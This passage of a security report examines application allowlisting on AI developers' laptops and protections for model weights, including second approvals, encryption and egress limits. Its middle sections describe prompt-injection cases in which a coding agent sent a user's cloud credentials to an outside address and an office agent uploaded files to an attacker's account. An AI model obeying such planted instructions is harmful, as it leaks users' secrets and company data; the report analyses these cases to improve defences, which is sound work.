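| Publisher's signature | The publisher's key signed the file, and nobody has changed it since | A new entry when the publisher or its certificate changes | The program keeps working |
| Path | The file is in an approved folder | Few new entries, but the company must control who can write to the folder | The program keeps working if it stays in the folder |
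| Trusted installer | An approved distribution tool put the file on the device | The company has to distribute its software through that tool | The program keeps working if the tool delivered the update |

A hash is the strictest test, because changing any part of a file changes its hash. A matching hash shows that a file is the approved one, but not that the company was right to approve it. Sedgewick and colleagues note that an outdated list of hashes blocks new versions of software and still allows old versions with known flaws. They suggest checking an update's signature before adding its hash to the list.

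Rules based on signatures need less work because they still apply after a program is updated. The publisher signs each file with a secret key, and a certificate ties that key to the publisher's name. But a rule that allows a publisher covers everything the publisher signs, including products the company doesn't want and old versions with known flaws. On Windows, a company can write a narrower rule that names the publisher, the file and the lowest acceptable version, which blocks outdated copies while still allowing updates. A company can also sign its internal programs with its own key so that the allowlist can recognise them.

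A path rule allows files to run based only on their location. It is worthless for a folder such as Downloads, where anyone using the computer can put a file. It works much better for a folder that only administrators can change, which Windows checks by default. This check helps less in a company where many engineers are administrators of their own laptops, because malicious software that gains an engineer's rights could also write to the folder.

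The trusted installer is the most convenient of the four for a large company. Microsoft's *Automatically allow apps deployed by a managed installer* describes how it works on Windows. An organization designates its software distribution tool as trusted. Windows then monitors that tool and any process it starts, and tags each file they write. App Control lets a tagged file run unless a rule forbids it.

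Microsoft warns that relying on these tags gives weaker guarantees than explicit rules. Some installers open the new program as soon as they finish, and Windows may then also tag any files the program writes during its first run. When a program updates itself, the new files have no tag and may not run. Microsoft also says Windows can't tag software installed before a customer turned the feature on, so existing programs need their own rules.

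fapolicyd relies on a similar kind of trust. Red Hat's *Blocking and allowing applications by using fapolicyd* explains that it trusts any program that the system's package manager, the standard tool for installing Linux software, has correctly installed. Updates through the package manager register automatically, and anything else needs a custom rule. By default, though, fapolicyd doesn't check whether a file has changed since its installation. Someone with enough rights to replace a trusted file could then run something else in its place. An administrator can turn on a check of each file's hash, which slows the system down, or of its size, which is fast but which an attacker can defeat by making the replacement the same length.

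Sedgewick and colleagues recommend combining signatures with hashes where a company can manage the work. In an example from Microsoft, an administrator sets up a reference server with all the software that a department's servers need. Windows scans it and creates publisher rules for the signed software, plus a hash rule for one unsigned program that the department wrote. The administrator first runs the policy without enforcement, adds rules for any software it missed, and then enforces it. Updates from the publishers need no further work, but the department's own program needs a new hash whenever it changes, which Microsoft assumes is rare. At an AI company, where engineers change their own programs many times a day, the hash rule would be out of date almost immediately.

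### From monitoring to enforcement

Companies usually start an allowlist in a monitoring mode, which records programs the rules would have blocked but lets them run. Administrators can then find missing approvals before the allowlist interrupts anyone's work. North Pole Security suggests moving from monitoring to enforcement one department at a time.

Caution is justified because a badly configured fapolicyd can leave a system unable to function, according to STIG Viewer's *Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026), a configuration standard for US defence systems. Bad configuration can also cause problems with containers, the self-contained packages in which engineers run much of their server software. This matters to AI developers, who use containers heavily.

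A company can also build its first list by scanning a computer. Sedgewick and colleagues advise using a freshly installed machine that no ordinary user has touched, because a scan of a used one could approve malicious software that is already there. The same risk arises when a company turns its monitoring records into approvals. Any intruder's program that ran during the trial will appear in the records, and someone has to notice it among the legitimate tools.

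Monitoring alone doesn't block programs. It can help the security team find an intruder, but only after the malicious program has run. A company can remain in monitoring mode by accident or for convenience. New Windows policies start in this mode, and the administrator has to remove a setting to begin enforcement. Another option returns a computer to monitoring if an essential driver fails during startup, so that Windows can still load. A company that says it "has deployed" allowlisting may therefore be blocking unapproved programs on all of its laptops, some of them or none.

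### Distributing rules, granting exceptions and withdrawing approval

A company with thousands of laptops needs to manage its rules centrally. Santa can receive them from a server, and Microsoft distributes App Control policies through Intune, its service for managing company devices. If the server fails, Santa keeps enforcing the last rules it received, according to North Pole Security. The laptop stays protected, but after a week offline it lacks that week's new blocks. The rules also need protection, because an intruder who can edit them can approve any program. Windows accepts unsigned policies by default, but a company can require every policy to be signed.

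Even a well-kept list will block something an employee needs. The employee then asks for an exception, and the company has to decide who approves it, which devices it covers and when it ends. Workshop, a management service that North Pole Security sells for Santa, lets employees approve software themselves, ask a designated approver, or rely on votes from colleagues. North Pole Security advertises approval within minutes.

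The three routes give very different protection. An engineer who has been tricked into downloading a fake tool will approve it because they believe it is genuine. Requiring a fingerprint shows that somebody was at the keyboard, which stops a remote intruder from approving programs with a stolen password, but a tricked engineer will provide the fingerprint too. A designated approver is more likely to notice the fake, provided that they look at the program before approving it.

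Workshop can also automatically approve programs from public software collections, such as Homebrew and npm. This removes many approval requests, but it adds to the company's supply-chain risk because the company depends on the security of the people who publish those packages.

The broadest exception suspends enforcement of the allowlist for the whole machine. Santa has a Temporary Monitor Mode, which North Pole Security says helps developers. While it is on, any unknown program can run unless a rule blocks it. A rule that approves one program on one laptop for a day would solve most of the same problems at much less risk. As of version 2026.8, Workshop customers can write rules that apply only for a set time and have Santa close the program when the time runs out.

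If a thief steals a publisher's signing key, the authority that issued the certificate can revoke it to signal that it should no longer be trusted, but a device may still allow programs signed with it. Santa's certificate rules don't check for revocation or expiry, so a company that has approved the certificate needs to learn of the theft and add a block itself. Windows has an option to treat programs signed with a revoked certificate as unsigned, so that they run only if another rule allows them. Both systems normally check programs at launch, so a program that is already running may continue until someone stops it.

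### What official guidance recommends

Sedgewick and colleagues consider allowlisting most practical on computers that a company manages centrally and that run much the same programs every day. They strongly recommend it for high-risk machines where security matters more than convenience. They advise weighing the benefit against the disruption for ordinary office computers. They also expect a company to need dedicated staff to run the allowlisting system. A laptop at an AI developer is a difficult case because it can be a high-risk machine whose programs change all the time.

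Australia gives application control more prominence, including it in the Essential Eight, a set of eight basic protections against cyberattack. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model and ISM mapping* dates the accompanying maturity model, which grades how thoroughly an organisation has adopted the measures, to June 2017. Microsoft summarises the Australian advice as four steps: identify the approved programs, write rules that allow only those, manage changes to the rules through a formal process, and check the rules frequently. Organisations may identify programs by hash, publisher certificate or path, although path rules depend on correct folder permissions. Microsoft's older tool, AppLocker, is enough for the first maturity level, but the second and third call for App Control.

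An organisation can make exceptions and still reach its target maturity level. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) asks it to regularly review each exception, including whether it is still needed, and the protections that compensate for it. The directorate describes the eight measures as a minimum that won't stop every threat.

Many organisations find even that minimum difficult. IDM's *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight* (2026) reports that 22 per cent of Australian federal bodies reached the second level overall in 2025. The figure was 25 per cent in 2023, before the directorate made that level harder to reach. These numbers cover all eight measures together, so we can't tell from them how many bodies fell short on application control.

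### Computers that build new programs

Software engineers constantly create programs that can't be listed in advance. They write source code, turn it into a program with a tool called a compiler, and run the program to test it. Each new build usually has a new hash, and no outside publisher has signed it, so an allowlist can't distinguish it from a program an attacker has just written. Coding agents add to the problem because they also write, build and run programs, often faster than a person could review them.

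Building software also creates programs that exist only for a moment. North Pole Security warns that a strict setting in Santa, on by default in Lockdown mode, blocks any program that Santa can't read, including these short-lived files. Microsoft describes a similar problem with trusted installers when a program generates another and immediately tries to run it.

#### Rules for locally built code

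Santa can automatically allow programs that engineers build themselves. The company marks a tool at the end of the build process as an approved compiler, and whenever that tool writes a new program, Santa creates a rule that lets the program run. The rule lasts six months and applies only on the computer that built the program, so a copy on a colleague's laptop needs separate approval to run. Engineers can then work in Lockdown mode, while Santa still blocks unknown programs that arrive by email.

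Under this rule, a file is approved automatically if an approved compiler on the laptop produced it, so no one evaluates who wrote the code or what it does. Programs built by an intruder who can already use the compiler, or by an agent that follows planted instructions, are approved just as the engineer's are.

Microsoft recommends blocking certain legitimate tools that attackers can exploit, including one of its own tools for building software, unless the organisation absolutely needs them. An accountant doesn't need a compiler, but an AI researcher can't work without one. The company therefore often has to loosen the rules for the people whose laptops most need protection.

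Google's experience suggests that engineers can work under this approach. North Pole Security states that Google used it on more than 100,000 Macs for over a decade without breaking developers' workflows. The company sells the product, and its claim is about convenience, not the number of intrusions prevented. Still, few employers have as many engineers as Google, so an AI developer would struggle to argue that a software company can't use allowlisting.

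#### Separate build machines

A company can instead build programs on a central server. Engineers write code on their laptops and send it to the server, which builds the program and signs it with the company's key. The laptops accept that signature, so they need no special rule for compilers. The server can also require a second person to review the code, which restores the human judgment that automatic approval removes.

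This would slow engineers down, because many of them build and test a program dozens of times before it is ready for anyone else to see, and waiting for a review each time would be too slow to be practical. They could run unfinished programs on a remote test machine, so that nothing unapproved runs on the laptop, but the test machine would need its own protection. The signing key also becomes a very valuable target, since whoever controls it can get a program approved on every laptop in the company.

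Anthropic reports that its secure build pipeline verifies signatures to protect its software from tampering. It doesn't link this to the rules on employees' laptops.

#### Restricted devices for access to the weights

The strictest option is to give people with access to the weights a second computer used only for that access. It needs only a few programs, perhaps a browser, a tool for connecting to the servers and the security software. It has no compiler, coding agent or email. Such a short list rarely changes, so even hash rules are manageable, and the machine is the kind on which NIST says allowlisting works best.

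Using a separate restricted laptop has drawbacks beyond its price. People have to switch machines and will be tempted to move files between them. The company also has to block access to the weights from every other device, because otherwise an intruder can attack the ordinary laptop instead. Some researchers also need to write new code that works directly with the weights. They can use the restricted laptop only to connect to a server where that code runs, and the laptop's allowlist doesn't control what happens on the server.

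For devices that can reach the weights, this third arrangement is still the best of the three, because administrators need access to the weights far less often than they need a compiler. It would be excessive for people who only use an unreleased model. For them, rules for locally built code are a reasonable compromise, as long as the company can quickly cut off a compromised account.

#### Computers that run coding agents

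An ordinary allowlist doesn't distinguish between a program an engineer starts and one an agent starts. From version 2026.9, Santa lets Workshop customers distinguish the two by labeling each run of Claude Code and everything it starts. The security team can then see which programs belonged to which session. Other rules can check for the label, so a company could let its engineers use a tool while denying it to their agents.

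Santa can also keep a program from running until someone touches a physical security key or a fingerprint sensor. An agent can't do that by itself, so this is a useful check on a few sensitive tools, such as one that connects to the servers holding the weights. It would fail as a general rule, because an engineer who has to approve forty harmless launches in a morning will soon start approving them without reading the requests.

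### What Anthropic has said about its own use

Anthropic listed binary allowlisting among the main additions to its security when it activated the ASL-3 protections in May 2025. It uses allowlisting alongside endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records activity on a device, raises alerts and can stop suspicious processes. Anthropic says the two block "less sophisticated malware" on its devices and help guard against attacks that begin with an employee's laptop or phone.

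This claim is sensible but narrower than the ASL-3 target, because some of the attackers in scope can write or buy sophisticated malicious software. Anthropic doesn't claim that allowlisting would stop them, so meeting the target depends on its other protections, including second approvals and limits on outgoing data. Anthropic counted more than 100 controls in all.

The claim covers allowlisting and EDR as a pair, so readers can't tell how much each contributes. Anthropic added that industry experience has shown such controls to be particularly effective, but gave no figures. A developer could get a fair estimate of what allowlisting adds from its own records. While one group of laptops is still in monitoring mode, the security team could count the malicious programs that ran on them but that the rules would have blocked, then subtract those that EDR caught.

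Elsewhere Anthropic described allowlisting as an established practice at other security-conscious organisations, and its own limits on outgoing data as more unusual. That is accurate, but allowlisting varies so much that readers can learn little from the name alone. Anthropic did not specify whether it identifies programs by hash or by publisher, how it treats code that its engineers build, or how many exceptions it allows. It acknowledged that exceptions were a problem across its controls, and its plans included reducing exceptions and bypasses and tracking more closely whether staff resolve them on time.

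## What an allowlist leaves open, and whether it meets its objective

An attacker too sophisticated for Anthropic's allowlisting and EDR to block could use a program already on the allowlist, and so might not have to defeat it.

When a company adds a program to its allowlist, it approves an identity, such as one exact file or everything that one publisher signs. The operating system checks that identity when the program starts. After that, the program can do whatever its code and the user's permissions allow. A company that approves a web browser so that its staff can read documentation has also approved a tool for uploading files to almost any website. If it approves a coding agent, it has approved a program that routinely reads the user's files, runs commands and opens network connections.

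After an incident described below, Anthropic's engineers decided that the list of network addresses an agent may contact was better understood as a "capability grant" than as the filter on destinations they had taken it for. Approving an address makes every function at that address available to an attacker, and approving a program likewise makes every function of that program available.

Some other approval systems list the permissions that each approval grants. One is OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one online service access to their account on another. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ISM September 2026 changes* (2026), an update to the Australian government's security manual, recommends that only an administrator be able to approve an outside application through OAuth. It also recommends reviewing the approvals and their permissions at least every six months, to revoke unused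 applications and excessive permissions.

An entry in an application allowlist usually has no permissions attached. A reviewer can ask whether anyone still needs the program, but can't use the entry to limit what the program does. The company needs other controls to do that, such as a firewall. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Operating system hardening* (2026) recommends a software firewall on each computer that lets only approved applications use the network. A text editor could then run without being able to send anything over the network.

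### Gaps in the list

#### Interpreters and scripts

An interpreter is a program that reads instructions from a text file, called a script, and carries them out. Python, the language of most AI research, works this way. When an approved interpreter runs a script, the allowlist may never check the script itself. Sedgewick and colleagues report that some products can allow or block each script separately, while others can only allow or block a whole scripting language, generally by blocking its interpreter.

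The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that application control cover scripts, software libraries, installers and several other kinds of file as well as programs. It also recommends stopping ordinary users from running script engines such as PowerShell and the Windows command prompt. That rule is reasonable in an accounts department, but it would stop work at an AI developer, where researchers and coding agents write new scripts all day. Scripts are therefore probably the largest gap in an allowlist on a researcher's laptop.

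#### Flaws in approved programs

An attacker who exploits a flaw in an approved browser can make it carry out their instructions without launching a new file. Sedgewick and colleagues note that most allowlisting products check files in storage and don't protect programs once they are in memory. The allowlist may still stop the attacker if they next try to start a program of their own.

Legitimate software can pose a risk even when it works as designed. By default, most allowlists approve the Windows tools that Microsoft advises blocking. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends adding Microsoft's blocklist for these tools and a second blocklist for drivers with known flaws.

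#### Stolen signing keys and trusted installers

Someone who steals a publisher's signing key can sign their own program so that it passes the check. The Australian Signals Directorate asks organisations that use publisher rules to name the product as well as the publisher. This blocks the publisher's other products but does little against the thief, who can sign a program under any product name.

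Trusted installers create a similar exposure, because an intruder who takes over the distribution tool can get their own software approved automatically.

#### Standing exceptions

Companies tend to grant exceptions for a good reason and then forget about them. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's current rule, revised in June 2026, only local administrator accounts and emergency accounts should be able to disable, bypass or be exempt from application control. That exception covers few people in most offices, but it could cover many of the people who can access the model weights at a company whose engineers administer their own laptops.

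Allowlisting is still useful despite these gaps. The Australian Signals Directorate calls it one of the most effective ways to protect a system, and an attacker who can't run their own tools has to manage with whatever is installed. But the directorate also warns against replacing antivirus and other security software with it. Three cases at Anthropic show why other controls are needed.

### A harmful prompt in an approved agent

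In February 2026 Anthropic ran a controlled exercise against its own staff. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt with a friendly request to run it, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. The prompt read like routine set-up instructions, but one step told Claude to read the cloud service login details stored on the laptop and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the details in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt.

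An application allowlist would probably have blocked nothing, because the employee started an approved agent and the agent could do the rest with ordinary tools. Checking the user's identity wouldn't have helped, because the right employee was using the right laptop. Asking the employee to confirm each step might have helped a little, but Claude Code users approve about 93% of permission requests.

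The model's own defences failed for a related reason. They are designed to detect instructions that conflict with what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic also reports that roughly 0.1% of single attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security company. The benchmark tests resistance to prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in what a model reads). The comparison with 24 out of 25 is rough because Anthropic does not specify which model it used in the exercise, but the difference is so large that the apparent source of an instruction probably matters a great deal. The exercise repeated one prompt, so it doesn't show how often such tricks work in general.

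Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would work in this situation. Egress controls could block the transfer whatever its purpose, and file restrictions could keep the login details out of the agent's reach. Either would have stopped this theft, but file restrictions are safer because they work even if the attacker finds a permitted route out.

After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in the company's chat system to discuss it, and somebody pointed out that some internal agents read those messages. The prompt could now reach agents that nobody had tried to trick. Anthropic added a distinctive piece of text to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. An application allowlist would not block this route either, because every agent that reads the chat is an approved program.

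### Files sent to an approved address

The second case concerned Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. It ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and could access only the folder the user had chosen. It could contact only approved network addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs in order to work.

An outside party reported a way to steal files from it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and uploaded them to that account. The egress control allowed the upload because the destination was Anthropic's address, and Anthropic said the sandbox had worked perfectly even though the data was exfiltrated.

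This allowlist contained addresses, but the same mistake can be made with a list of programs. The company had approved the address only for sending the user's requests to Claude. The same address also accepted file uploads to any customer's account, and the rule could not allow one use without the other. A shorter list wouldn't have fixed this, because the product needed the address that the attacker used.

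Anthropic fixed this by narrowing the rule. A checkpoint inside the virtual machine now inspects traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use anyone else's key. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

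Companies can rarely apply the same fix to programs. Anthropic could tell its own sessions from an attacker's because it issued the tokens. A company that approves someone else's browser has no equivalent way to tell wanted uploads from unwanted ones, so it has to limit what the browser can reach.

Anthropic had built the failed part itself, while the standard virtual machine software held up. Anthropic advises particular caution about custom components. For application allowlisting, this suggests reviewing most closely what the company has added to a well-tested product, such as its automatic approval rules and exception process.

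### Settings that took effect before consent

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code to Anthropic. Three of them let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to anything.

In the simplest case, a developer downloads someone else's project to review it. The project includes a settings file, which can specify commands for Claude Code to run automatically. Claude Code was designed to prompt users to confirm that they trusted the folder, but it read the settings at startup, before the prompt appeared. An attacker who had put a command in the settings could therefore run it on the developer's computer without their consent.

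With an allowlist, the operating system would have blocked the attacker's command if it tried to start an unapproved program, but not if it used only the command line and other approved tools. Nobody had approved the settings file that determined what Claude Code did, although the company had approved Claude Code itself.

Anthropic fixed all three cases by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before it reads or acts on a project's settings. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project like receiving a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the computer. The fix still relies on the user's judgment, because someone who trusts a malicious project will let its commands run.

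Users received the fix as a software update, which a hash-based allowlist would block until someone approved the new version. Sedgewick and colleagues suggest that an allowlisting product may be unsuitable if administrators have to switch it off to install security updates.

### Which EU objectives allowlisting can meet

A company that has signed the EU Code of Practice needs to know how far allowlisting counts towards its commitments. Two objectives in the Code's Appendix 4 come close to describing allowlisting, though the appendix doesn't name it.

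#### Malicious code on devices

Objective 4.1(4) is to reduce the risk of "vulnerability exploitation and malicious code execution". The listed measure is regular software updates.

Allowlisting helps a lot with the part of the objective about malicious code, where updates do the least. It helps less if the malicious code is a script, and hardly at all if it is a prompt for an approved agent.

Allowlisting does much less to prevent the exploitation of vulnerabilities. An allowlist can block old versions and unapproved programs that have flaws, but it can't repair a flaw in a program that employees need. A signatory would therefore struggle to justify replacing updates with allowlisting. Using both is the obvious answer, and it needs no special justification because the signatory is still following the listed measure.

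In the appendix's section on assurance, Samwald and colleagues also list EDR for detecting suspicious activity on all networks and devices. A company that followed the list exactly would have updates and EDR, but might have no rule that stops an unknown program from starting. Under one of the Code's opening principles, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, which gives a regulator some grounds to ask for more. If most leading developers use allowlisting, a signatory that doesn't should expect to explain why.

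#### Software that can reach the weights

Objective 4.3(1) is to prevent unnecessary access to unreleased weights through the interfaces people and programs use to reach them. Samwald and colleagues pair this objective with explicit authorization of "only required software and persons". Logins that need more than a password enforce the authorization, which is checked at least every six months.

An application allowlist controls which programs may run on a laptop, but the objective is to authorize only required software to reach the weights. Suppose a laptop has fifty approved programs, and only one needs to connect to the servers that hold the weights. The allowlist doesn't distinguish that program from the other forty-nine. If the others can also use the engineer's login, the company hasn't prevented unnecessary access.

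The servers therefore have to provide most of the protection, by accepting connections only from particular software and particular people. Allowlisting helps by reducing the number of programs that could misuse a connection. On a separate laptop that has three programs and is used only to access the weights, allowlisting comes close to meeting the software part of the objective, but it does not help restrict access to authorized people.

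The Australian Signals Directorate asks organisations to validate their application control rules at least once a year. A signatory that relied on those rules to control access to the weights, and validated them only once a year, would miss the Code's six-month limit.

### What incomplete coverage costs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 laptops. The allowlist blocks unapproved programs on 940 of them and only monitors on 40, and the other 20 are not enrolled. The developer could truthfully report that it had deployed allowlisting on 98% of its laptops, even though an unapproved program would run on 60 of them, or 6%.

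An attacker usually tries more than one. If the attacker reaches one laptop at random, the chance that it blocks the program is 0.94. The chance that five laptops all block it is 0.94 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.73. So the chance that at least one of the five is open is:

1 − 0.94^5 ≈ 27%

With 20 laptops it is 1 − 0.94^20, or about 71%. The table shows how the result changes as the company closes the gap.

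| Open laptops out of 1,000 | Attacker reaches 5 | Attacker reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 27% | 71% |
| 30 | 14% | 46% |
| 10 | 5% | 18% |

The calculation assumes that:

- the attacker reaches laptops at random, and each one is as likely to be open as any other;
- the attacker's program would work on any open laptop, and the other 940 always block it;
- nobody at the company reacts between the attempts.

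The assumption about randomness is the least realistic. Open laptops are likely to belong to engineers, who ask for the most exceptions and are the people an attacker most wants to reach. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 laptops can reach the weights, and that 20 of those 50 are open. An attacker who reaches five of the 50 then has a better than 90% chance of finding an open one, even though only 6% of all the laptops are open. If none of the 60 open laptops can reach the weights, the 6% figure overstates the risk of theft.

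The assumption that nobody reacts is too pessimistic for a well-run company. The first laptop the attacker reaches has a 94% chance of blocking the program, and each block can leave a record. An attacker who tries 20 laptops will almost certainly be blocked several times. If the security team reads the records promptly, it may catch the attacker before they find a laptop that allows the program.

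An intruder who gets into an open laptop still has to reach the servers and get the weights out. A company can refuse access to the weights from any laptop that isn't enrolled and enforcing the rules, in which case the 60 open laptops matter much less. OpenAI has a comparable aim for its research systems. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI designed its network controls so that an intruder who compromises one workload can't, from that alone, reach the internet or other internal networks.

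The calculation leaves out attacks through approved programs. The prompt from Anthropic's February exercise might work on any of the 1,000 laptops that had the coding agent installed, including the 940 that enforce the allowlist. Raising coverage from 94% to 100% would not reduce this risk.

### Evidence that the objective has been met

The company can start by measuring coverage, the share of laptops that block unapproved programs, both overall and among laptops that can reach the weights. It should count its laptops from an independent source, such as login records, because the allowlisting system's own list will omit any that were never enrolled.

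What the company counts as allowlisting also matters. The Australian Signals Directorate excludes several things that companies might present as application control, including a portal of approved software, filters on downloads, and an online check of a program's reputation. A company should also report which kinds of file its rules cover, because rules that cover all ordinary programs but no scripts would leave a large gap in an AI laboratory.

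Besides the total number of exceptions, the company should report how much each one allows, how old it is, and whether it has outlasted its original reason. Two hundred exceptions that each allow one program for one day could be less dangerous than a single folder that has been exempt for two years. A laptop counts as open for as long as an engineer has it temporarily switched to monitoring. Anthropic's 2025 plans to reduce its exceptions did not include any of these figures.

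Blocked launches show that the rules are in effect. The Australian Signals Directorate asks organisations at its second and third maturity levels to keep central records of both allowed and blocked launches, ideally with the file's name, the time and the user. The number of blocks is hard to interpret without investigating them. A thousand a week may mean the company is under attack, or that its list is missing tools that engineers need. Zero may mean nobody tried to run an unlisted program, or that the laptops stopped sending records. Better measures are whether the security team can explain a sample of the blocks, and how quickly it investigated them.

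Attack tests give the most direct evidence. A tester can try to launch a harmless unapproved program on a random sample of laptops and count how often it runs. The sample has to be fairly large, because if 6% of laptops are open, there is about a 5% chance that the program would be blocked in all of 50 random tests. A clean result from 50 laptops therefore only just rules out the gap in the example, and ruling out a 1% gap with the same confidence takes about 300 laptops. The company could avoid the sampling problem by testing every laptop it manages, but that would still miss the ones it doesn't know about.

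The tests also need repeating, since new laptops, updates and exceptions change the result. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was investing in using its own models to test the security boundaries of its research environments continuously with simulated attacks.

A company could reasonably claim to have met the malicious-code part of objective 4.1(4) for unapproved programs if it could show that almost every laptop enforces the rules, that few old exceptions remain, that it investigates blocked launches promptly, and that test programs fail to run. The claim wouldn't cover attacks through approved programs, which need a separate test in which an employee gives an approved agent a harmful prompt and the testers check whether the login details or the weights get out.

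## Protecting the weights: second approvals, encryption and limits on outgoing data

An intruder who takes over an engineer's laptop still has to get access to the weights, read them and move them out of the company's network. Two-party authorization makes access harder, encryption makes a copied file unreadable without its key, and limits on outgoing data can slow the theft enough for someone to notice it.

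### Two-party authorization

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) compared two-party authorization to a vault that opens only with two people's keys. Anthropic wanted developers to apply this control to every system they use to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model. Nobody has standing access under this design, so an engineer who needs the weights must ask a coworker for temporary access each time.

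In the version Anthropic described in May 2025, each request needs a physical security key, a reason and a second person's authorization, and the permission expires automatically.

A thief who steals only a password fails because they also need the key. A thief who controls the engineer's laptop may get further, but still has to give a reason that a colleague believes. Access also expires, so if an engineer needs the weights for two hours a week, the account gives no access to them for the other 166.

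The thief can still wait for a genuine approval and act before it expires. The second person may also approve requests out of habit, as many users of Claude Code do with its permission prompts. A colleague who sees the same plausible justification every week will probably stop reading it. A company could test for this by sending its approvers occasional fake requests and counting how many they refuse.

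Two insiders who work together can satisfy a second-approval rule, since one can ask and the other approve. The only obstacle left is a record with both their names on it. The US government's standard catalogue of security controls suggests rotating the approvers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts that catalogue for AI developers defending against the most capable states. It would also require one of the two people to come from the most thoroughly vetted staff, and it suggests splitting the cryptographic key so that neither person holds all of it.

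Second approvals protect against collusion much better when the system picks the approver at random than when the requester does the choosing. Suppose 50 people can approve requests and two of them are colluding. If one of the two makes a request and can choose the approver, they can always choose their accomplice. If the system picks one of the other 49 at random, it picks the accomplice about 2% of the time, and otherwise an honest colleague sees the dubious request.

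The servers that run a model read its weights constantly without needing approval for each read, so someone who can change the code on those servers may not need to request access to the weights. Anthropic therefore requires cryptographic signatures on all code changes to the repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure, additional reviews for some of these changes, and named owners for critical parts of the code. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

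### Encryption in storage, in transit and in use

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a list of recommended controls, advises developers to encrypt weights in storage and in transit. It also recommends using hardware-based encryption for stored copies and keeping weights on secure servers instead of local devices.

Encryption in storage protects against someone who steals a disk or finds a forgotten backup. It does little against an intruder who controls a server that is allowed to decrypt the files, because the intruder can use that server to decrypt them. Encryption in transit protects against someone who taps a cable, including the cables inside the data centre, which matter because a large model runs on many chips that constantly exchange data.

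Neither protects the weights while a chip is calculating with them, because the chip needs the unencrypted numbers in its memory. On an ordinary server, an administrator can read that memory. Confidential computing aims to prevent this by making the chip, or part of it, a secure area that the rest of the server can't read.

#### How a chip proves what it is running

Before the developer lets a chip have the weights, it needs evidence that the chip is genuine and is running the right software. The process that supplies this evidence is called attestation. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues describe, it works roughly like this:

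1. During manufacture, the chip's maker builds in a secret key that serves as the chip's identity.
2. When the chip starts, it measures the software it loads, in effect taking a fingerprint of each piece.
3. The chip signs these measurements with a key that the rest of the server can't read.
4. The developer's system checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the approved software.
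5. If everything matches, the developer's system sends the encrypted weights and a way to decrypt them that only this chip can use.
6. The chip shuts the rest of the server out of its memory, decrypts the weights and does the calculation. It encrypts any results before it lets the server read that memory again.

An administrator who copies the server's disk or its ordinary memory then gets only encrypted data. But the developer still has to trust several things:

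- **The chip's maker.** Someone who tampers with the design or the manufacturing can build in a way around every later step.
- **The approved software.** Attestation shows which software is running, so software with a flaw in it passes.
- **The system that checks the measurements.** Anyone who can edit its list of approved software can have the weights sent to a program of their own.
- **The chip's physical protection.** The weights are unencrypted inside it, so a well-equipped laboratory may be able to get at them.

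Current products fall short on some of these points. Thiergart and colleagues say the memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a secure area in the server's main processor, but that the AI chip alone should control it. They also warn that an attacker might leak data by combining several permitted operations, which current products have no mechanism to prevent.

Vendors of commercial confidential computing products also exclude physical attacks from the threats they claim to resist. This matters to the dispute over whether Anthropic's cloud providers could take its weights. Confidential computing gives good protection against a cloud administrator who has only software access, but much less assurance against a provider that can remove a chip from its own data center and study it.

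Demand for better hardware seems high. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere ranked areas of AI security by importance. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. Several of the paper's writers work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits. They disclosed this and listed the recommendations that help Irregular's business, which include neither hardware item.

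#### OpenAI's statement of August 2026

The stricter controls that OpenAI announced for Astra on 7 August 2026 included "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". OpenAI gave no technical detail, so the phrase could mean anything from new keys for stored files to confidential computing on every chip that runs Astra. To judge the change, an outsider would need to know whether it covers weights in use, who holds the keys, and whether a cloud provider's staff could decrypt anything. The pause on Astra work that did not yet meet the new controls is better evidence that OpenAI took them seriously, because it delayed that work.

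### Limits on outgoing data

Most stolen secrets are small. A password fits in a text message, and no practical limit on network traffic would stop it from leaving. The weights of a frontier model are enormous by comparison, so a defender who restricts how fast data can leave can make the theft take a long time. The time is

T = S / r

where S is the size of the weights and r is the rate at which the thief can send them. For an assumed model of 1 terabyte, a rate of 1 gigabit per second gives about 2.2 hours, which is one quiet night. At 1 megabyte per second the theft takes 11.6 days, and at 100 kilobytes per second it takes 116 days.

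A thief can shorten this by compressing the weights or by using several channels at once. If compression makes the files c times smaller and the thief has n channels, each with the same limit, then

T = S / (c × n × r)

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that a thief could compress weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss, which would cut some thefts from months to days. The factor of 16 comes from tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model, and the highest figures are extrapolations. Even the lower one changes the picture:

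| Limit on outgoing data | No compression | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 17 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 7.2 days | 1.2 days |

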